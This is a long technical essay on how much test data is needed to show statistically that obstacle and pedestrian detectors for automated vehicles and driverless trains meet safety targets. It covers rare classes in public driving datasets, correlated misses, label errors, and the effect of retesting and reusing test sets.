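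In one common case, a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system that has logged about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, more than twice what the table requires at 99% confidence. The hourly calculation assumes that the chance of failure in the next moment does not depend on what has happened before. This assumption does not hold for an operating system, which hardly ever fails within microseconds of starting up but is certain to fail within microseconds once a fatal sequence of events is nearly complete.

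Treating each run from start-up to shutdown as a single trial avoids this difficulty but raises another. Hardly any run repeats the exact inputs and timing of an earlier one, and Ladkin argues that the result holds only if exactly the recorded inputs occur again in future use. This condition is stricter than the coin-toss model's, which is only that past and future cases are random draws from the same mix. Even the weaker condition is very hard to demonstrate for an operating system in a new application, yet Annex D describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

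The bands apply to complete safety functions, including their hardware, and only to failures that the standard classes as random. Software failures are classed as systematic, and for these the standard recommends development methods instead of setting a numerical target. Ladkin and Littlewood think that software still inherits a reliability requirement from the function it serves, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated that the requirement was met. A detector that finds 3,000 wheelchair users in a row therefore reaches the number for SIL 3 but does not, on that basis, comply with the standard.

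### Where published analyses get their numbers

Several published analyses do this kind of calculation. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a deliberately simplified vehicle that drives along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. Werling and colleagues consider a car in a traffic jam whose lane is partly blocked by a stopped vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build a safety argument for a detector that must find a stopped car ahead, using KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from around Karlsruhe. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analyse cameras that detect obstacles in front of driverless freight trains.

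| Analysis | Limit | Encounters | Chance that a miss does harm | Miss rate per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaicenavicius and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ collisions per km | 1 per 100 km | 100% | 10⁻³ allowed |
| Werling and colleagues | 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour | 1 per 50 hours | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ allowed |
| Salay and colleagues | none set | 80 per hour | 100% | 10⁻⁴ calculated |
| Gleirscher and colleagues | 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour | 1 per 12 hours | not included | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ allowed, 4 × 10⁻⁹ calculated |

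Werling and colleagues derive their limit from human drivers. Their example assumes ten deaths per billion hours of manual driving under the same conditions and allows blocked lanes to account for a tenth of that rate, or one death per billion hours. If the car never reacted to blocked lanes, it would cause a fatal accident every 500 hours, so it may fail to react to only one blocked lane in two million. They warn that they chose the example's numbers for clarity, sometimes at the expense of realism.

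Werling and colleagues estimate that about two million trials without a failure are needed. That many trials bring the best estimate down to the target, assuming all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, but they give only about 63% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the target. Reaching 95% confidence takes six million failure-free trials, or 300 million hours of driving. Even two million trials are not feasible on the road or on a test track, so the researchers turn to redundant sensors.

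The encounter rate is an estimate too, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues compute an upper bound for it from road data and another for the miss rate from detector tests. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, their product has at most a 10% chance of being too low.

They also calculate how much data this takes for a limit of one collision in a million kilometres, at 90% confidence. The engineers have to show that the detector misses at most one object in 1,000 and that the road has at most one object per 1,000 km. If both true rates are half their limits, 15,922 detector tests and 26,498 km of road data each have an 80% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 64% if the two sets of data are independent. Showing the collision limit directly would take 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

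The saving comes entirely from testing the detector separately. On a road with one object every 2,000 km, a car would have to drive almost 32 million km to meet 15,922 of them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest using laboratory experiments for the detector tests, but the result then depends on how well the experiments represent the road.

### From single frames to encounters

A vehicle approaching an object sees it in many frames, and the chance of missing it in all of them depends on how correlated the misses are. A system with ten chances to detect an object and a 10% miss rate on each will miss all ten once in ten billion encounters if the misses are independent. If it misses the same objects every time, it will fail to detect one object in ten.

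Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case when they argue that a vehicle is safe, so they don't count extra frames as reducing the chance of a miss. To prove a vehicle unsafe, they instead assume that misses are independent across frames, so that the result doesn't depend on a pessimistic assumption.

Salay and colleagues assume independence in an argument for safety. Their vehicle travels at 40 km/h and meets a stopped car at every intersection, 80 times an hour. Each approach lasts at most 55 frames, and as in the stopped-car example above, a crash requires missing at least 14 of them. As a precaution, they count every approach with 14 misses as a crash, even though some would end safely.

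They divide the scenes into two slices and compute a 99% confidence limit on the miss rate per frame in each:

| Slice | Frames tested | Frames missed | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded scenes | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Weighting these results by how common the scenes are gives about one crash in 10,000 encounters, or one in 125 hours of driving. Crowded scenes make up only about 3.5% of the data but contribute 89% of the calculated risk, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them. The upper limit on their miss rate is higher because there were only 67 crowded frames. Converting miss rates into crash rates magnifies the difference, because 14 misses become much more likely as the miss rate per frame rises.

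For the same reason, the choice of confidence interval greatly affects the result. Salay and colleagues use the Wald interval, which gives an upper limit of 11% for three misses in 67 frames. The exact Clopper-Pearson limit is about 15%. Using it raises the chance of 14 or more misses from 0.2% to almost 4% and makes the calculated crash rate 16 times as high.

Salay and colleagues make an even bigger assumption, that misses are independent from frame to frame. They concede that a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in all the others. If every miss were like this, about 5% of approaches would end in a crash, roughly 500 times their figure.

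### A railway detector held to SIL 3

Gleirscher and colleagues assume the detectors are independent. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour, the lenient end of SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They expect two obstacles or degraded camera views a day, so the system can miss about one in 800,000 of these and still meet the limit.

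No single detector comes close to the limit. According to the reports they cite, both neural networks and conventional image processing currently miss at least 2% of obstacles, and their calculation assumes 4%. A pair of independent detectors, in which either one can raise the alarm, would miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour, which is still more than a thousand times the limit. (Their paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, an arithmetic error that *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) corrected later that year.) Three such pairs, independent of each other, would miss four obstacles in a billion, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is almost 300 times better than required.

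The result does not allow for obstacles that are hard for every camera-based detector. If all six detectors missed just one obstacle in 800,000 for the same reason, those misses alone would use up the SIL 3 allowance. Ruling this out by testing the complete system would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, which at two obstacles a day means 30 million hours of operation. Peleska and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, so they rely on newer standards that also cover the failures of imperfectly trained networks.

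## What a few hundred labelled instances can show

Meeting a target of 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. Researchers often use public driving datasets to test a detector on rare road users. These datasets contain up to millions of labels, but few belong to rare classes, and many of those show the same object repeatedly.

### Rare classes in public datasets

nuScenes, which the company now called Motional released in full in 2019, consists of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Twice a second, annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each object and assigned it to one of 23 classes. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the dataset's statistics, lists the boxes per class:

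| Class | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Adult pedestrians | 208,240 |
| Children | 2,066 |
| Strollers | 1,072 |
| Police officers | 727 |
| Wheelchairs | 503 |
| Ambulances | 49 |

The full list adds up to 1,166,187 boxes, but the same card gives the dataset's total as 1.4 million. The list probably leaves out the test scenes, which contain about 15% of the labelled frames.

The dataset's documentation confirms that ambulances are the rarest class. *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports in its supplement that the detection benchmark merges or removes every class with fewer than 10,000 boxes. The benchmark groups police officers and children with pedestrians and leaves out wheelchairs and strollers. A detector could miss every wheelchair in nuScenes without lowering its score, so its published score is no evidence of how well it detects wheelchair users.

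Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) write in *Argoverse 2* that earlier datasets did not allow anyone to evaluate the detection of strollers and wheelchairs, a gap they set out to close. Their dataset has 1,000 scenes of 15 seconds each from six American cities, with boxes ten times a second. They picked the scenes by hand to include crowds, bad weather and under-represented objects. Of the 30 classes, 26 have at least 6,000 boxes, which they consider enough for training and evaluation. Wheelchairs rank 26th by frequency on the documentation page for Argoverse's *Sensor Dataset*, so they are probably the least common class that qualifies.

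That is at least twelve times as many wheelchair boxes as in nuScenes, but much of the increase comes from labelling each object more often. A wheelchair that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 150 boxes in Argoverse 2 and 40 in nuScenes. Wilson and colleagues kept their dataset about as large as its predecessors because university groups already find several terabytes of recordings hard to handle.

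Only part of each dataset is available for testing, because a detector must be tested on objects it did not see in training. nuScenes has 28,130 labelled frames for training, 6,019 for validation and 6,008 for the final test. If the 503 wheelchair boxes are spread evenly over the training and validation frames, about 89 of them are in the validation set. Argoverse 2 has 150 validation scenes, and an even spread would put 900 of 6,000 wheelchair boxes there. A company that trained its detector on other data could use all the public labels for testing.

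### Boxes and tracks

Annotators give the boxes around one physical object a common identifier, and together these boxes form a track. BDD100K, another large driving dataset, has a set of videos with labelled tracks, and the supplement to *BDD100K* counts both boxes and tracks. The bounds in this table are 95% upper bounds for a detector that misses nothing:

| Class | Boxes | Tracks | Boxes per track | Bound counting boxes | Bound counting tracks |
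|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 33,000 | 1,800 | 18 | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| Riders | 23,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 0.01% | 0.30% |
| Motorcycles | 13,000 | 685 | 19 | 0.02% | 0.44% |
| Trains | 1,900 | 34 | 56 | 0.16% | 8.4% |

For trains, the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 50. Suppose a detector fails to recognise one train in 20 and misses those trains in every frame. It has a 17% chance of finding all 34 trains. If it does, engineers who counted boxes would state a bound of 0.16% on its miss rate, which is actually 5%.

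A smaller part of BDD100K, in which annotators outlined objects pixel by pixel, has 369 motorcycle outlines and 117 train outlines. These come from 21 motorcycles and four trains, so the bounds on the failure rate are 13% for motorcycles and 53% for trains.

The nuScenes class list doesn't give track counts, but the minimum number can be worked out from the scene length. An object gets at most about 40 boxes in a 20-second scene, so the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs. If a detector found all 13, the bound on its failure rate would be 21%. The 89 boxes in the validation set could come from as few as three wheelchairs, and the bound would then be 63%. For Argoverse 2, the same calculation gives a minimum of 40 wheelchairs in the whole dataset and six in the validation set, with bounds of 7.2% and 39%.

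A track is the closest thing these datasets have to an encounter, but a clip can start when a person is already close to the vehicle, or end before the detector would have had to react. A track may also show a parked motorcycle that the vehicle never had to react to. In BDD100K, about 70% of the motorcycle boxes are marked as occluded, meaning that something hides part of the motorcycle. If the safety requirement covers only motorcycles in plain view, fewer trials remain.

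### The effective sample size

Counting tracks gives no credit for seeing the same motorcycle a second time, from another angle or distance. Counting boxes gives full credit. The effective sample size lies in between: it is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the data in hand. For n boxes in tracks of m boxes each, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between misses in two boxes of the same track. It is 0 if a miss in one box makes a miss in another no more likely, and 1 if the detector always finds an object either in all of its boxes or in none.

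The formula comes from the variance of the number of misses. If a detector misses each box independently with probability p, the variance for a track of m boxes is m × p(1 − p). A correlation of ρ between misses adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of boxes, so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent boxes that would estimate the miss rate with the same uncertainty.

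Motorcycles in BDD100K have 19 boxes per track. If boxes in the same track have a correlation of 0.5, the number of boxes must be divided by 1 + 18 × 0.5 = 10, so the 13,000 boxes are equivalent to 1,300 independent ones.

| Correlation | Motorcycles: effective sample size | Bound | Trains: effective sample size | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 | 0.02% | 1,900 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 0.06% | 290 | 1.0% |
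| 0.5 | 1,300 | 0.23% | 67 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 685 | 0.44% | 34 | 8.4% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between boxes in the same track reduces the effective number of boxes by almost two-thirds for motorcycles and by 85% for trains, because the reduction grows with the length of the track.

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that when errors are rare, the correlation between two sensors' errors is roughly the probability that one sensor errs given that the other has. The same algebra holds for two boxes in a track. At a correlation of 0.5, a detector that misses a motorcycle in one box also misses it in about half of the other 18. Misses therefore come in groups of about ten, which is why the effective sample shrinks by a factor of ten.

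Berk and colleagues also explain that errors persist because a low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object usually affects a sensor for a few seconds, and therefore for many measurements in a row. It is therefore natural to start by assuming that errors in neighbouring frames are highly correlated.

Engineers cannot estimate the correlation between misses from a test that had none. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the detector that missed some motorcycles, but then they have to argue that the new version fails in the same pattern. Without such an argument, the safe value is 1, which means counting each track as a single instance.

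The formula also assumes tracks of equal length. Suppose half of the motorcycles have 4 boxes each and the other half have 34. The average is still 19, but most boxes belong to long tracks, and missing a long track means missing more boxes. The correct value for m is the average track length weighted by boxes, which is about 31. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size drops from 1,300 to about 820.

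These figures all apply to the miss rate per box. The BDD100K motorcycles provide at most 685 trials for the miss rate per encounter, no matter how correlated the boxes are.

### Shared streets, days and cities

Tracks can also depend on one another. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes come from only 83 logs, or continuous recordings, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), an account by people who helped build the dataset. A log supplies 12 scenes on average, and these may share the same weather, light and part of town. They also share a vehicle and any dirt on its lenses.

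Suppose a detector misses every wheelchair user on wet evenings and nobody at any other time, and 5% of drives are on wet evenings. If engineers test it on 83 wheelchair users from 83 separate drives, the detector has a 1.4% chance of finding them all. If the 83 people come from only ten drives, the chance rises to 60%. In both cases, if the detector finds all 83, the engineers would state with a nominal 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 3.5%, although it is really 5%. With ten drives, they would make this error 60% of the time.

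Conditions shared by a whole drive, such as darkness, strongly affect detectors. In the nuScenes supplement, an early detector using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scored 36% lower on night scenes than on the full validation set, and two early camera detectors scored 55% and 58% lower. In BDD100K, a detector trained only on daytime images had an average precision of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on other images. Drops this large make it hard to treat ten pedestrians from one night drive as ten independent trials.

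Cities matter for similar reasons. Miami and Pittsburgh account for 704 of the 1,000 scenes in Argoverse 2, while Palo Alto has 22. Wilson and colleagues mention that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit. Most of the motorcycles in a test on this dataset are therefore probably from Miami.

The formula for effective sample size also applies to tracks grouped by street or drive, just as it applies to boxes grouped by track. If the 685 motorcycles in BDD100K came in groups of five from the same street, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they would count as 685 / 1.8, or about 380 independent motorcycles. The bound would rise from 0.44% to 0.78%.

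Using training and test scenes from the same streets creates a further problem. Wilson and colleagues divided their scenes at random and note that the maps of different scenes may overlap. A test object may then appear against a background that was also in the training data, which could make it easier to detect than on an unfamiliar street. Putting all the scenes from one drive or district in either the training set or the test set avoids this, but leaves fewer independent groups to test on.

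### Doubt about independence

Engineers can seldom prove that their trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how much a remaining doubt should count after a test without failures. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: x, the probability that a trial fails, and λ, the probability that the next trial fails after a failure. All n trials succeed with probability

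(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, a failure does not change the odds for the next trial, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every trial has the same result as the first, so the probability of a test with no failures is 1 − x, however long the test.

Between these extremes, correlation can quickly make a clean test much less informative. At λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A detector with a 1% miss rate then has a 73% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss, compared with 4.9% if the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate after 300 clean trials is 8.8%, rather than the 1% it would be under independence.

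Salako and Zhao treat λ as unknown. Their assessor has a prior distribution for the failure probability, but states only how likely the trials are to be positively or negatively correlated. Many joint priors fit these statements. Salako and Zhao's theorem identifies the one that gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the system meets its target. This worst-case prior assigns the doubt about positive correlation to systems that miss the target but have perfectly correlated trials, because such systems are likely to pass and longer testing does not expose them.

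With this prior, the assessor's confidence rises as successes accumulate, peaks, and then falls towards zero. This happens with any nonzero initial doubt about positive correlation, however small. Doubt about negative correlation has no noticeable effect.

A simplified example with three possibilities shows the mechanism. Before the test, an assessor assigns a 90% probability that the detector is good and misses one person in 10,000, and a 9% probability that it is bad and misses one in 100. The remaining 1% is the probability that the detector is equally bad and the test's trials are perfectly correlated.

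| Trials without a miss | Probability that the detector is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 300 | 98.4% |
| 3,000 | 98.5% |
| 30,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

If the test is sound, the first few hundred successes all but rule out a bad detector. But over 100,000 trials, even the good detector should miss about ten people. If no misses have been recorded by then, it is more likely that the test cannot reveal them than that a good detector passed a sound test.

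*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) requires the assessor to know even less, only the probability that the system meets a stricter engineering goal. One of its examples has 100,000 trials without a failure and an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 0.0047%. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, the bound is 10%, more than 2,000 times as high.

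Confidence does not keep falling if the system might be entirely free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might be. Instead, it levels off below 100% as the run of successes grows. Salako and Zhao do not expect software for automated vehicles to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. A few isolated failures among many successes can also reverse the decline, because they show that the trials are not perfectly correlated. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty as further successes follow, though this may take a great many trials.

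The decline does not apply to a few hundred wheelchair users, since it sets in only when the test is long enough for a good detector to have failed. In the simplified example, the 1% doubt lowers confidence by about one percentage point after 300 trials. The model also covers only dependence between successive trials, not among tracks that share a street or a day, and perfect correlation between strangers on different streets is hard to believe. But Salako and Zhao point out that a long run of successes can also come from test cases that are too easy or from a procedure that fails to recognise failures, and labels can cause both problems.

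### Objects that never reach the test

Fong and colleagues report that the makers of nuScenes discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, because such boxes probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. This is reasonable for objects that the vehicle could not have sensed and did not need to sense. But a lidar detector will almost never find a person who returns no laser pulses, and a test on these labels never counts that person as a miss. Adding more scenes labelled by the same rule does not correct this. The rule can cause the opposite error for a camera detector, because annotators kept objects that only the lidar or radar could see, and the test penalises the detector for missing them.

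The makers also threw out whole scenes when they could not align the camera and lidar recordings well enough. For nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 single images, they removed some images that were too light or too dark, although Berk and colleagues name a blinding sun as one cause of error. To protect privacy, they checked the thousand images with the largest pedestrians and removed about 50 that showed people close to the camera, who are the people a vehicle most needs to detect.

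Argoverse 2 has labels only for objects within five metres of the area where vehicles can drive, so someone sitting on a front porch has no box. Its labels can also stop when something blocks the view of an object. These rules make sense for a research dataset, but they narrow the claim. A bound from nuScenes applies only to wheelchair users who returned at least one lidar or radar point, in scenes where the sensors were working well together.

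### When labels are wrong

Labels can also be wrong by accident. Suppose a test set has 3,000 labelled wheelchair users and 1% of the labels are false, for instance because an annotator mistook a shopping trolley for a wheelchair. A perfect detector would report no wheelchair user in those 30 places, so its apparent miss rate would be 1%, ten times a target of 0.1%. Engineers can correct this error with fairly little effort by looking at each apparent miss.

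A missing label does more damage, because nobody reviews a place where both the annotator and the detector reported nothing. Let u be the share of real wheelchair users without a label. The true miss rate is then

(1 − u) × (miss rate on labelled people) + u × (miss rate on unlabelled people)

If u is 1% and the detector never misses a labelled person, its true miss rate can be anything from 0% to 1%. To meet a target of 0.1%, it must miss at most one in ten of the unlabelled people. They are likely to be hard to detect, since whatever hid them from the annotator may also hide them from the detector. The engineers could show that the detector meets the target at 95% confidence if it detected all of 29 such people, but they would first have to find those 29 by some other means, such as a second sensor or a different team of annotators.

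A small rate of labelling errors in a common class can also hide a large share of a rare one. If 0.1% of the boxes labelled as adult pedestrians in nuScenes were really wheelchair users, about 208 boxes would be missing from the wheelchair class, which has 503 labelled boxes. A detector could do badly on all the missing boxes without affecting the wheelchair result.

Fong and colleagues write that the makers of driving datasets rarely discuss how they check their labels, partly because outside firms do the labelling and keep their procedures private. Scale AI labelled nuScenes and carried out several undocumented rounds of checks. The dataset's makers then inspected every track themselves. When they watched videos of the scenes with the boxes drawn in, they still found several unlabelled objects. They had the omissions corrected and describe the annotations as highly accurate, but they give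 no error rate, so the 1% used above is an assumption.

Measuring the label-error rate takes as many cases as the detector test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, auditors would have to check the labels of 2,995 independently chosen wheelchair users and find no errors.

### The best bounds these datasets could give

The final table does not correct for any of these problems. It is calculated as if every track were an independent encounter, the labels were correct and complete, and the detector had not trained on any of the data and missed nothing. The last assumption is generous. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), the detector CenterPoint had an average precision of only 3.5 out of 100 on the rare classes of nuScenes and 30.2 on those of Argoverse 2, probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class.

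For nuScenes, the table gives the minimum number of tracks, if every object stays in view for a whole scene, and the maximum, if every box shows a different object. Wheelchairs would reach the 299 tracks needed for a 1% target only if they averaged fewer than two boxes each, or less than a second in view. Police officers could average at most two boxes and strollers at most four. In Argoverse 2, 6,000 wheelchair boxes would yield 299 tracks if each wheelchair were in view for only about two seconds. A 0.1% target would require three wheelchairs in every scene, and a 0.01% target would require 30.

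| Class and dataset | Tracks | 95% bound with no misses | Meets 1%? (299 tracks) | Meets 0.1%? (2,995 tracks) | Meets 0.01%? (29,956 tracks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, BDD100K | 1,800 | 0.17% | Yes | No | No |
| Riders, BDD100K | 1,000 | 0.30% | Yes | No | No |
| Motorcycles, BDD100K | 685 | 0.44% | Yes | No | No |
| Trains, BDD100K | 34 | 8.4% | No | No | No |
| Wheelchairs, Argoverse 2 | 40 or more | 7.2% or lower | Unlikely | Very unlikely | No |
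| Strollers, nuScenes | 27 to 1,072 | 0.28% to 10.5% | Unlikely | No | No |
| Police officers, nuScenes | 19 to 727 | 0.41% to 15% | Unlikely | No | No |
| Wheelchairs, nuScenes | 13 to 503 | 0.59% to 21% | Very unlikely | No | No |
| Ambulances, nuScenes | 2 to 49 | 5.9% to 78% | No | No | No |

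## Retesting after a failure and testing many slices at once

The calculations so far assume that engineers test one detector once, on one slice. In practice, they repair and retest a detector that fails, and they need results for many slices. Both give a bad detector extra chances to pass.

### The reactor protection test

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility's plan to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a safe shutdown. The licence depended on other arguments, but the utility volunteered a statistical test. It had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and everyone agreed that they could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly.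 Showing with 99% confidence that the software meets the target requires 4,603 demands without a failure.

The parties then asked what should happen if the software failed on one of the test demands. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so the utility would have to fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This seemed cautious, because the software would get no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

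Littlewood and Wright object that the proposal also ignores the failure itself. Even unfixed software would eventually pass if the utility repeated the test often enough. Software with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1% chance of passing each time. Testing it until it passes would take about 99,000 demands on average, and it would fail about 99 of them. Someone who saw only the last 4,603 demands would conclude with 99% confidence that it met the target.

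Retesting also raises a detector's chance of eventually passing. A detector that misses 1% of wheelchair users has a 5% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. If the test requires a lower confidence level, this takes fewer attempts.

### A stopping rule that counts earlier failures

Littlewood and Wright's alternative is a Bayesian rule that counts earlier failures. With a uniform prior on the failure probability, the updated distribution after r failures in n demands is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r + 1. The software passes when this distribution gives at least a 99% probability that the failure probability is below one in 1,000.

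Only the totals matter, so the utility can calculate the requirements before testing starts. The last column belongs to a stricter rule, explained below.

| Failures so far | Total demands required | Total under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the software fails on demand 1,000, it has to handle another 5,635 without a failure, about 1,000 more than in the original test. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last one, it needs only 2,033 more. The second test is longer than the first if the failure comes before demand 2,033, and shorter if it comes after.

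Each total is one lower than the Clopper-Pearson method gives for a test that allows the same number of failures. But that method requires engineers to fix the number of allowed failures in advance, while this rule extends the test after each failure. Software with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1% chance of passing at the first attempt, but a 2.4% chance of passing by the fourth. The rule is therefore too lenient for an assessor who wants to limit how often bad software passes. Extending the test does not affect the Bayesian probability, which depends on the results and the prior, not on the test plan.

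Littlewood and Wright have a different worry about their rule. Being 99% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. They prefer to require a stated probability that the software will handle its next m demands without a failure. After n demands without a failure, this probability is

(n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

After 4,602 clean demands, the probability of no failures is 99% for the next 46 demands but only 82% for the next 1,000. The last column of the table uses the requirement for 46 demands. Under this rule, even a failure on the last demand of the first test requires a second test of 4,627 demands, slightly longer than the first. Littlewood and Wright consider this an advantage because a failure always counts against the software.

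### When the repair is retraining

Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is pessimistic because it ignores the benefit of removing a fault, though Littlewood and Wright point out that a single fault may contribute very little to the failure rate. The assumption is also optimistic, because a bad repair could introduce new faults that make the software far worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model does not allow for this.

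In a conventional program, engineers may be able to show that a repair affects only a small part of the code. But retraining a neural network changes weights that many of its outputs share, so a detector retrained to find one wheelchair user may start to miss others it used to find. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, warn that a change may improve a model's overall performance but worsen it for minority subgroups.

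The old detector's successes are then weak evidence about the new one, so they give little reason to shorten the next test after a late miss. A cautious assessor could require the longer of the full original test and the test from Littlewood and Wright's rule.

Another option needs no assumption about what retraining does. The engineers test every version on fresh encounters and divide the 5% chance of error among the attempts, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each later one. However many versions they try, the chance that any version with too high a miss rate passes stays below 5%. For a target of 0.1%, the first three tests take 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 encounters without a miss, instead of 2,995 for a single test. The increase is modest, but each test needs thousands of wheelchair users who were not in the previous ones.

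### Testing again on the same people

Rare cases are hard to find, so engineers may prefer to reuse the ones they have. Suppose a detector misses three of 300 wheelchair users, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on its miss rate. The engineers inspect the three misses, add those images to the training data, retrain the detector and run the same test. The detector now finds all 300, and the formula gives a bound of 1%.

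That bound is worthless because the detector may have memorised those three people and still be as likely as before to miss anyone else. The formula assumes that a bad detector is unlikely to get through the test without a miss, but a detector that has already learned the test examples is almost certain to do so.

Reusing a test set can lead to harmful changes being approved, even when the test images are kept out of the training data. Feng and colleagues showed this in a simulation that started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, learning only whether each was approved, and built on the approved ones. Each test had a nominal 10% chance of wrongly approving a change, but the developer got at least one harmful change approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test results indicated that the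 model had improved, although on average it had got worse.

Honest developers can run into the same problem. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a researcher tests a model properly and builds a better one the next day. The researcher chose the second model after seeing the first one's result, so the old test set is no longer a true test of the second model. The textbook recommends keeping several test sets and using each one only for development after its round of testing is over.

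Reuse can still be valid if the developers learn very little from each test. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) proposes keeping the test set secret and telling developers only whether each version passed. Their next version can then depend on the test set only through the answers so far. Ten tests can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences of answers, so dividing the 5% chance of error by 1,024 covers every version the developers might submit. If they retire the set as soon as a version passes, every earlier answer must have been a fail. That leaves only ten possible versions, so dividing by ten is enough.

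Applied to zero-failure tests of ten versions, with a target of 0.1%, these arrangements require:

| Arrangement | Wheelchair users required |
|---|---|
| One secret set, retired after the first pass | 5,296 |
| One secret set, used for all ten versions | 9,923 |
| A fresh set for each version | up to 52,960 |

A secret set that the engineers retire after the first pass is thus less than twice the size of an ordinary single-use set. Feng and colleagues think such corrections can be stricter than necessary, because successive versions of a model tend to be similar. In another of their simulations, with 800 test cases and 15 tests, a method that accounts for this similarity approved 5.5 changes on average, compared with two under the standard correction.

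The drawback of keeping the test set secret is that developers learn that the detector missed someone, but not whom. The reactor regulator wanted every discovered fault removed, which is impossible without seeing the fault. If a regulator wants the same for detectors, the engineers have to examine the test set after a miss and collect a new one for the retest. They can still use the old set to find and fix faults.

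Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day. For a rare slice, however, finding examples takes more work than labelling them. At the earlier rate of one wheelchair user every 10,000 hours, finding 5,296 of them would take about 53 million hours of driving.

### Two claims about many slices

Suppose the engineers test 20 slices, each with its own target, and release the detector only if it passes all 20 tests. Testing each slice at 95% confidence is then enough to support the claim that every slice meets its target, with no correction for the number of slices. If one slice has too high a miss rate, the detector has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test, and the other 19 tests cannot make its release more likely.

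Good detectors rarely pass when they must pass on every slice. A detector ten times better than its target has a 74% chance of passing one zero-failure test, as calculated earlier. Its chance of passing on all of 20 independent slices is 0.05^(20/10), or 0.25%, and on average it fails on about five. To have a 90% chance of passing all 20, it would have to be about 570 times better than its target on every slice.

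Allowing a few misses helps a lot, as it does with a single slice. The next table is for a target miss rate of at most 0.1% on each slice and a detector with a true miss rate of 0.01%.

| Misses allowed per slice | Encounters per slice | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 18% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 59% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 85% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 98% |

If a detector fails on five slices, retesting only those five repeats the mistake in the reactor proposal. A second attempt on fresh encounters gives a slice just short of its target almost a 10% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%.

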